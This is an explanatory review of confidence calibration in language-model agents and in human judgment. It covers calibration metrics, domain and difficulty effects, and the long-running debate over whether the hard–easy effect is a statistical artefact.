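# Domain-dependent miscalibration in language models and its consequences for delegated action

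## What it means for confidence to match accuracy

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task without a person approving each step. If one fixes a login bug and reports that it is 80% sure the patch is correct, someone has to choose between merging the patch unreviewed and spending half an hour reading it. The 80% is the agent's confidence, which is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer or action being correct. It helps with the choice only if it has a known relation to how often such patches work.

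A team that faces this choice fifty times a day will probably write a rule, such as merging when confidence is 80% or above and escalating the rest, which means passing those decisions to a person instead of acting on them. This kind of rule is a confidence gate. The right threshold depends on how much harm a bad merge does compared with the effort of a review, but any threshold is useful only if the stated confidence corresponds to how often the merges are correct.

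### Scoring ten patches

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the confidence takes, where $c$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition is about groups of answers. A single patch works or fails, and either result is compatible with an honest 80%.

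So take ten patches from an invented agent that only ever reports 80% or 30%.

| Patch | Confidence | Worked? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.3 | yes | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.265 |

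The simplest summary is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) borrows this measure from psychology. For the agent's ten patches, it is 0.55 − 0.50, or +0.05; a negative value would mean underconfidence. The result is small because two larger errors partly cancel. Three of the five patches at 80% worked, so the agent's confidence was 20 points too high there. Two of the five at 30% worked, so its confidence was 10 points too low.

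Expected calibration error (ECE) stops such errors from cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$, with accuracy $a_m$ and average confidence $c_m$. For the ten patches, the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, as Michael and colleagues point out, so it should be reported with the overconfidence score.

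ECE is also less reliable than its wide use suggests. Lin and colleagues list its known faults: the value depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, these choices can change which method comes out ahead, and small samples bias the estimate. A perfectly calibrated agent would look miscalibrated on almost any sample as small as those in the table. Even if the agent's 80% were exactly right, five patches would show exactly four successes only about 41% of the time. Five patches at 30% can never match, because no whole number of successes out of five equals 30%.

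The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The ten patches score 0.265. An agent that reported 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so these confidences were slightly worse than none.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they expected. Under squared error, a forecaster's best policy is to report their real probability. His worked example has ten rain forecasts that score 0.19, whereas always forecasting the actual rain frequency of 30% would have scored 0.42. (He summed the error over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.) He also warned that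 forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, because usefulness also depends on how often they are close to 0 or 100%.

A later decomposition makes that warning exact. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out the version that Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(a_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

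where $\bar a$ is overall accuracy. The calibration term is zero when every bin's confidence equals its accuracy. The resolution term grows as the bins differ in how often their answers are right, which is what a person sorting patches cares about. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten patches the sum is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.250 = 0.265. The agent loses a little by misstating its numbers and gains almost nothing from having two of them.

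### Two agents with the same Brier score

A calibrated agent's confidence reports can be less useful than a miscalibrated agent's. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 60. The flat agent reports its average success rate, 60%, on every task. The inflated agent has an 80% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 40% chance on the other half. It can always tell which half a task belongs to, but it adds 20 points to each estimate, so it reports 100% and 60%.

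| | Flat agent | Inflated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | +0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to sort its tasks by risk. An 80% confidence threshold would escalate all of its work, and a 50% threshold would escalate none. The inflated agent fails on one in five of the tasks it rates as certain, but its scores still separate the safer half of its tasks from the riskier half.

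The usual measure of this second quality, discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The inflated agent scores only 0.71, even though it ranks its tasks perfectly by their chance of success, because some tasks with an 80% chance fail and some with a 40% chance succeed.

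*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains how to build the curve from human subjects' confidence ratings. Each confidence level serves as a cut-off, and the curve plots the share of correct answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. In the table of ten patches, a cut-off of 0.8 includes three of the five that worked and two of the five that failed, and the area under the full curve (AUROC) is 0.60. Psychologists use "sensitivity" for how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and "bias" for over- or underconfidence. Fleming and Lau caution that the same person tends to show more sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one, so a difference in AUROC may reflect the tasks more than the person.

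AUROC depends only on rank order, so adding 20 points to every confidence leaves it unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider this a weakness for deployment, where people act on the number itself. That criticism is fair, but the inflated agent is still the better one to have. Subtracting 20 points from its reports makes it calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.20, whereas no adjustment to the flat agent's constant 60% can distinguish one task from another. The repair does assume that someone knows the error and that it is the same everywhere.

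### Difficulty and domain

A model's accuracy affects its calibration scores, which complicates comparisons between models or fields. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. With accuracy $a$, its ECE is $\lvert a - q\rvert$. Two models that are certain of everything, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, therefore get ECEs of 0.10 and 0.40, although they express identical confidence. Across 40 experimental comparisons between pairs of real models, the difference in accuracy was strongly negatively correlated with the difference in ECE (−0.67).

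A model that reports 80% confidence on every answer will look well calibrated in fields where it is right 80% of the time, overconfident in harder fields and underconfident in easier ones. This is one way to produce the hard–easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence on easy tasks.

Difficulty here means the chance that a particular person or model will fail, which may have little to do with how hard the task looks to someone else. Michael and colleagues use a related measure that doesn't depend on who is answering. Their test asks for a stranger's age at death, and they define difficulty as 1 minus the success rate of the best possible answer. On this measure, guessing within 20 years is easy when the stranger is a man who has reached 80, and guessing within one year is hard when told only the person's sex.

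A domain is a field or kind of task, such as law, a programming language or loan approval, that a person can identify before checking the answer. This makes domains practical to use, because anyone can see that a patch is written in Rust when it arrives, even though nobody knows its true chance of failure. Domain-dependent miscalibration is a gap between confidence and accuracy whose size or sign differs between domains. Such gaps can cancel in a pooled average, as they did between the 80% and 30% patches.

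### Where the number comes from

All these formulas require a confidence value as input. There is no single way to get this value from a language model, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating it into three families.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so one way to measure its confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, because the product tends to be lower for longer answers. Both calculations require access to the token probabilities, which a model's provider may not offer. Both also depend on wording, because the model splits probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even though they are the same answer.

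Stated confidence is the number the model writes when a prompt asks for one. It works on almost any task, and it is normally the only measure of confidence available to a chat user or a downstream program. It can also be crude. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that the models of that time mostly gave multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which may imitate how people write about confidence.

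Another way to measure confidence is to run the same prompt several times and take the frequency of the most common answer, as in the experiments of *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026). This requires neither the model's probabilities nor asking it for a number. It takes little compute for a short question, but for an agent it requires repeating the whole task several times and then deciding whether two different patches count as the same answer.

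These methods give different results, and even the results of a single method can vary widely with the set-up. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four question sets. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its token probability. After a bare question, average token confidence was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The change in text also reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the method of measurement, and differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement between studies.

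*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also distinguishes in-advance confidence, an estimate of the chance of success before any attempt, from after-the-fact confidence in a finished answer. In-advance confidence is relevant to deciding whether to give an agent the task, and after-the-fact confidence to deciding whether to merge the result. The two can differ for the same task. In an example from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the estimate was 72% before any code existed and 92% once there was a patch to review, but the patch failed.

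An agent can be well calibrated on each step of a job and still be miscalibrated on the whole job. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the job succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, 50% is still right for each step, but the job never succeeds.

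### The early finding that models partly know what they know

Much of this vocabulary entered language-model research through *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were lettered and the model saw them before choosing. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

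For open questions, the researchers tried two other measures. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when a prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. To train the model to estimate P(IK), the researchers had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label.

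On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. On other kinds of task, it could rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.928, higher than on trivia itself, but had a Brier score of 0.194. It could already rank the sums by how likely it was to get them right, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. Adding arithmetic and two other kinds of task to the training cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained version's P(IK) scores were low throughout and its AUROC was only 0.606. Its calibration errors in the new domains were mostly due to underconfidence.

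Kadavath and colleagues also questioned whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or only how hard the question is in general. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, and each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty still accounts for a large part of what P(IK) measures.

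Developers have since published less on calibration than this start might suggest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers have studied calibration in agents. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to "the probability that I succeed" at a whole coding task. They and Barkan and colleagues both found overconfidence in every model they tested.

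## How human confidence varies with difficulty and domain

Psychologists were measuring the calibration of human confidence long before language models existed, mostly with one experiment. The subject reads a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, picks an answer, and writes down the probability that it is right. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, because a subject who thought an answer less than 50% likely would pick the other one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, told their subjects that 50% means complete uncertainty and 100% complete certainty. The researcher then compares confidence with accuracy over a few hundred questions.

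*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports results typical of the period. Subjects were right about 60% of the time when they reported 70% confidence, and about 75% of the time when they reported 90%. Answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Stating odds instead of percentages didn't help. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) describes an experiment in which subjects judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of 100:1, which implies 99% confidence, they were right 73% of the time. Subjects also seem to have believed the odds they gave, since 39 of 42 in a follow-up were willing to bet money on answers they had rated at 50:1 or better. The bets would have lost them more than $140 in total.

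Plous reports overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 points in more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behavior. This suggests that overconfidence isn't just a result of obscure questions, as early critics argued. A more recent reader survey by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) found a similar gap, with readers 72% sure on average and 60% right across ten questions.

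### How overconfidence changes with difficulty

The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on the questions. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, subjects judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time and 68% confident on average. Another group predicted whether 12 stocks would rise or fall, with 47% accuracy and 65% confidence. The gap narrowed on easier questions, and once accuracy passed roughly 75% to 80%, subjects became underconfident. According to Plous, the subjects' intelligence made no difference to the gap.

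The 1977 experiments graded questions by how many subjects got them right. That can inflate the hard–easy effect, and this problem is behind later claims that the effect is an artefact. In the 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore fixed difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and they counted a question as easy if the larger number was more than about 1.84 times the smaller. Subjects got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Even with this definition, 10 of the 12 untrained subjects were underconfident on the easy half.

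The study also included 15 people who had practiced giving calibrated answers, and eight experts. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, were psychologists and research assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence.

| Group | Share correct | Overconfidence | Crossover point | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +0.06 | 78% | 0.37 |
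| Trained | 67% | −0.03 | 63% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −0.07 | 58% | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the change in average confidence between the hard and easy halves, divided by the change in accuracy. The ideal is 1. At a sensitivity of 0.37, confidence drops by less than 4 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy, which is enough to produce overconfidence in the hard half and underconfidence in the easy half.

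All eight experts were underconfident overall. They knew that people tend to be too sure, and they overcorrected. They tracked difficulty better than the other groups, but a substantial hard–easy effect remained. The trained group's good result may be partly luck, because the test's difficulty happened to be close to their crossover point. Each crossover point comes from a straight line through two averages in a small group, so the figures are rough, but they show that the crossover point isn't fixed at 75% or 80% for everyone. This variation also makes it hard to conclude from a single test that one group is better calibrated than another.

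Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that people could easily learn to adjust for difficulty, because people have little evidence of how hard a question is apart from feeling unsure. That feeling can leave them too confident or not confident enough. When subjects marked easy questions as pure guesses, they were right about 60% of the time.

### Forecasters, physicians and other experts

Confidence can also diverge from accuracy when the questions' difficulty hardly changes. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which Plous recounts, 32 psychologists and students read a patient's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about the patient's personality. At first they were right 26% of the time, a little above chance, and 33% confident. As they read more, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more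 than 90% of them were overconfident. The practicing psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

Calibration also differs between professions. Plous plots American weather forecasters' rain probabilities beside physicians' probabilities that a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, but the physicians' patients had pneumonia much less often than the stated probabilities implied. We can't attribute the whole gap to poor self-knowledge, because the comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant and physicians who are afraid of missing a case have a reason to give high probabilities.

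According to Plous, professional oddsmakers and the expert bridge players in a 1987 study by Gideon Keren showed little or no overconfidence, like the forecasters. All three groups regularly find out how their judgments turned out, and a bridge player learns within minutes whether a contract succeeded.

Expertise without that kind of feedback seems to help less. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident in general and more confident when they were right, but they were at least as confident as the non-experts when they were wrong. Wrong answers matter most to anyone relying on an expert, and an expert's confidence gives no more warning of them than a non-expert's does.

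### The dispute over sensory judgments

Judgments about what people see, hear or feel long seemed to be an exception to human overconfidence. Baranski and Petrusic reviewed experiments going back to the 1880s, in which subjects who said they were guessing were right far more often than chance and subjects who said they were certain were almost always right. Both results point to underconfidence. In 1980 Robyn Dawes proposed as an explanation that people overrate their intellects but don't realize how accurate their senses are. Only one of his four perceptual experiments showed overconfidence. In 1993 Björkman, Juslin and Winman had subjects judge which of two weights was heavier and which of two distant rectangles was longer. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that the results suggested a general tendency toward underconfidence.

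Baranski and Petrusic suspected that the earlier tasks had mostly been too easy to produce overconfidence. In their first experiment, ten graduate students compared how far two short lines were from a marker between them. The longer distance was about 10% greater than the shorter in the easiest pairs and 3% greater in the hardest. Some trials emphasized speed, which made every comparison harder. The students were underconfident on easy comparisons and overconfident on difficult ones, as people are on general-knowledge questions.

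This result counts against the idea that people are always underconfident in sensory judgments. It leaves open the weaker claim that difficulty affects confidence in both domains, but people shift from overconfidence to underconfidence at a different accuracy in each. Keren's own 1988 study fits either reading. He found no overconfidence when subjects looked for the gap in a ring, but their underconfidence shrank when the gap was harder to see.

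### What feedback can teach

Weather forecasting has ideal conditions for learning calibration. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide program of rain probabilities in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) thought this daily practice probably explained the forecasters' skill. They were less sure about forecasts of quantities such as the next day's high temperature, where special instructions or the nature of the quantity might also have helped.

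There is a theoretical reason to expect feedback to affect calibration. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider a perfectly consistent reasoner, who obeys the rules of probability and updates on evidence. They show that such a reasoner should always expect to be calibrated when they learn every outcome before making the next judgment. Without feedback, a reasoner who regards a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also consider the events independent.

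Suppose a geologist is 70% sure that the rock formation under 50 wells contains oil, so she gives each well a 70% chance of producing. Either nearly all the wells will produce or none will, so her 70% can't match the share that do, even if it was the right number to state. If she drills one well at a time, the first few results will move her close to 0% or 100% for the rest. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the overconfidence in earlier experiments was real.

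Laboratory attempts to teach calibration had mixed results. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave subjects 200 questions per session and feedback on their calibration after each session. Almost all of the improvement over 11 sessions came after the first round of feedback, and a three-session course produced similar results. Training improved calibration modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Koriat and colleagues took the quick gain to mean that subjects had mostly learned to adjust the numbers they reported. Such an adjustment can fail when the questions change, because the size of the calibration error changes too.

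What the feedback is about also matters. Baranski and Petrusic told subjects after each difficult trial whether they had been right. The subjects became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than errors, but their calibration didn't improve. To improve it, they would have had to track how often they were right at each level of confidence.

Koriat and colleagues found a remedy that needs no feedback. They asked subjects to write all the reasons they could find for and against each answer before choosing. Most of the overconfidence disappeared, except at confidence levels of 90% and above. In a second experiment, subjects chose first and then wrote a single reason. Writing a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, but writing one in favor made no difference, probably because people already look for those. So part of the overconfidence comes from how people search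 for evidence, and better use of the probability scale won't remove it.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

By 2008 psychologists were using one word for several findings that seemed to conflict. People overrated their scores on hard quizzes but thought they were worse than average at juggling. They underrated their scores on easy quizzes but thought they were better than average at driving. Moore and Healy separate three things:

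- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, such as believing one got five answers right out of ten when the real score was three.
- Overplacement is thinking that one did better relative to other people than one did.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, for example, are right less than half the time on questions of this kind.

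The standard two-option experiment can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is overrating both their performance on that question and the accuracy of their belief. Moore and Healy avoid this problem by asking people about their total score on a quiz.

### Why a sensible person would misjudge hard and easy tests

Moore and Healy's explanation starts with a student who has finished a test and doesn't yet know her score. Before the test, she expected a score of $m$. Her actual score depends on how easy the test was for everyone, about which she was uncertain (variance $v_S$), and on her own luck or skill relative to others (variance $v_L$). Afterward she has a gut feeling, $y$, which is right on average but contains some error (variance $v_E$). If all of these follow bell curves, her best estimate of her score is

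$$\hat{x} = w\,m + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{v_E}{v_S + v_L + v_E}$$

The vaguer her gut feeling, the more weight she should put on what she expected. (The published formula has $v_L + v_E$ on top. That is the correct weight for estimating the average score of everyone else. For her own score it would imply shrinkage even if she knew the score exactly, which Moore and Healy rule out elsewhere in the paper.)

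Take a ten-question test on which she expected 5, with $v_S = 3$, $v_L = 1$ and $v_E = 1$. The weight on her expectation is then 0.2 for her own score and 0.4 for other people's. If her score equals the class average and her gut feeling happens to be exactly right, she will believe the following:

| Test | True score, hers and the average | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of the average |
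|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy | 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Suppose a test-taker initially expects everyone, including herself, to score about 5. On a hard test, she overestimates her score but still thinks she did worse than the others. On an easy test, she underestimates her score but thinks she did better than them. This happens because she knows less about other people's performance than about her own, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5. This pull toward the initial expectation could also contribute to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most.

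A student can overestimate her score on a hard test without being vain or careless. If she feels that she scored 1, she may be right or too pessimistic. She had expected about 5, so her real score is more likely to be above 1 than below it, and her best estimate is 1.8. That estimate looks like an error only to a researcher who already knows that the test was hard.

The argument also works for confidence in single answers. Suppose a person is equally likely to get a hard test, on which they answer 60% of questions correctly, or an easy one, on which they answer 90% correctly. They guess correctly which test they have 80% of the time. If the test seems hard, they should report 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% confidence. If it seems easy, they should report 84%. Both numbers are calibrated over the two tests together, but average confidence will be about 70% on the hard test, or 10 points too high,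 and about 80% on the easy test, or 10 points too low.

To test the account, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with easy, medium and hard ones in random order. Before and after each quiz, participants assigned a probability to every possible score, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Beforehand, they expected to score 5.36 on average. Afterward, they estimated that they had scored 8.64 on the easy quizzes, 5.93 on the medium ones and 1.50 on the hard ones. Their actual averages were 8.86, 5.92 and 0.71. As predicted, they placed themselves too high relative to others on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. People who were less sure of their own scores also made larger errors in the predicted direction.

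The hard quizzes are weaker evidence than they seem, because when the true score is near zero, almost any doubt raises the estimate, whatever the person had expected. Rational shrinkage can explain why errors change direction between hard and easy tests, but it doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges that participants thought had about a 90% chance of containing the true score did so only 73% of the time.

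Participants received full feedback after every quiz, but their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds. The model predicts this as well, because the quizzes came in random order and feedback on one gave participants little information about how hard the next would be.

In this model, domain could also matter apart from difficulty, because people may expect to do better at some tasks than others. Someone who expects to do poorly at comparing weights will pull their estimate of their performance toward a low number and end up underconfident, while someone who expects to do well at trivia will pull theirs toward a high one. Moore and Healy raise this as a possible explanation of the sensory dispute, but they couldn't test it because no experimenter on either side had asked subjects how well they expected to do.

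## How much of the hard–easy effect is a statistical artefact

Moore and Healy hold that people really do misjudge hard and easy tests, though for sensible reasons. Other researchers argued that much of the hard–easy effect comes from how experimenters pick questions and plot results, and that perfectly calibrated people would show it too. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) made a detailed version of this case in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* and checked it against 130 sets of data.

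The usual evidence is a graph of overconfidence against accuracy, with one point per test or per person, on which the hard–easy effect appears as a downward slope. A slope of −0.6 means that overconfidence grows by 6 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. The slope equals sensitivity to difficulty minus 1, so the sensitivity of 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in untrained subjects corresponds to a slope of −0.63.

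### Luck on both axes

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share correct, so the share correct appears on both axes of the graph. Anyone who scores well by chance moves right and down by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency. They illustrate it with four people (or topics) whose true accuracy and average confidence are both 75%. In the version below, each person takes a 20-question test.

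| Person | True accuracy | Average confidence | Score | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

Everyone in the table is well calibrated and finds the test equally hard. Yet the correlation between share correct and overconfidence is −1, and the crossover point is 75%, about where experiments tend to find it. This takes only a little luck. The scores are one question away from the expected 15, and with a 75% chance on each of 20 questions, the standard deviation is almost two questions.

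Average confidence also varies by chance, which weakens the correlation. But it varies less than accuracy, because each answer is scored as 0 or 1 while each confidence report lies between 50% and 100%.

Klayman and colleagues published a remedy in 1999. They split the questions in half and measured difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that a lucky score on one half did not affect the other. In their data on eight topics, the hard–easy effect was no longer significant after this correction.

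### Noise at the ends of the scale

On a two-choice test, people report confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets half the questions right can't be underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't be overconfident. These limits produce a hard–easy effect when people report their confidence with some random error, because error at the bottom of the scale can only raise the reported confidence and error at the top can only lower it. The limits alone don't produce the effect, since a perfect judge would report 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

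Juslin and colleagues estimated from almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory that this error has a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Suppose someone is certain of every answer and always right. Error can lower their reports but can't raise them above 100%, so their average report is about 94%. By the same reasoning, someone who is purely guessing reports about 56% on average. Error of this size would produce a slope of −0.22 even if everyone's underlying confidence were perfectly calibrated.

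### Regression toward the average

Random error also distorts results in the middle of the scale. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, compared two research traditions, one that sorted people's judgments by the objective probability of the event and found them too cautious, and another that sorted them by the probability people stated and found overconfidence. Random error can produce both results from the same judgments.

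Suppose that a third of days have a 10% chance of rain, a third have a 50% chance and a third have a 90% chance. A forecaster reports the right figure 80% of the time and each of the two wrong figures 10% of the time. On days with a true 90% chance, her average report is 0.8 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 78%, so she seems underconfident. On days when she reports 90%, the average true chance is also 78%, by the same calculation, so she seems overconfident.

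Juslin and colleagues separate two kinds of regression. Measurement regression comes from noise in the data, so a second test would put different people or topics at the extremes. Population regression comes from an imperfect correlation between true accuracy and true confidence. For example, someone may really be right 60% of the time on chemistry and 90% on geography, with average confidence of 70% and 80%, and a later test would show the same gaps. They accept that population regression is replicable but doubt that it reveals a bias in thinking, because a bias such as looking only for supporting evidence would have to reverse once accuracy passed 75%.

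### Trick questions

Another objection concerns how experimenters choose their questions. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, almost everyone wrongly picks New York, which makes the question attractive to quiz writers.

In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people answer such questions with cues that usually work. For example, when only one of two large West German cities had a soccer team in the top division, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this cue should be 91% confident. If the experimenter picks disproportionately many pairs in which the cue gives the wrong answer, accuracy drops, but the person has no reason to be less confident.

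To test the idea, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They also compared the populations of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people. On general knowledge, their average confidence was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. On the cities, their average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, so the overconfidence disappeared.

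Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were also much easier, so the hard–easy effect could explain the whole difference. They asked about randomly chosen US states and again found overconfidence. Accuracy was 68% for questions about population, 51% for voting rates and 49% for education levels. Juslin and colleagues answered that the artefacts predict overconfidence at such low accuracies anyway. This is true, but the artefacts can explain only a limited amount of it. People who can't tell which of two states has the higher voting rate can answer 50%, and reporting noise would add only about 6 points.

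Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by choosing 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence reappeared, which they took as evidence that it was caused by question selection rather than subject matter. However, they chose these questions by how many students had missed them. Even a perfectly calibrated judge looks overconfident on questions chosen this way, because the set contains more than its share of unlucky misses.

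The same students also estimated their scores after every 50 questions. On general knowledge they guessed about 25, close to the true average of 26. On the city questions they guessed about 27, when the true average was 36. The estimates hardly changed even though the scores did, which suggests that people are insensitive to difficulty. The ends of the scale can't explain this, because the students could guess any number from 0 to 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, citing the accurate estimates on general knowledge. In a second experiment the estimates followed accuracy more closely, rising from 52% to 64% as accuracy rose from 57% to 75%.

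### What remained after the corrections

Juslin and colleagues reviewed 130 data sets, all of which used two-choice general-knowledge questions. In 35 of them, the experimenters drew the questions at random from a defined category, such as all countries. In the other 95, they chose questions in some other way or didn't describe their method. Average confidence was 73% in both cases, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the rest.

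This supports the argument about trick questions, although part of Griffin and Tversky's reply still holds. Juslin and colleagues compared hard tests from the two groups, matched at an average accuracy of 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. So the way questions are chosen affects overconfidence even at the same difficulty, but hard questions produced some overconfidence when chosen at random too. Reporting noise at the ends of the scale would account for about half of the 5 points on the random questions.

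For 17 of their own data sets, the researchers could also correct the slope for noise at the ends of the scale and for linear dependency. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Slope | Variance in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions (95 sets) | −0.72 ± 0.10 | 70% |
| Random questions (35 sets) | −0.53 ± 0.15 | 58% |
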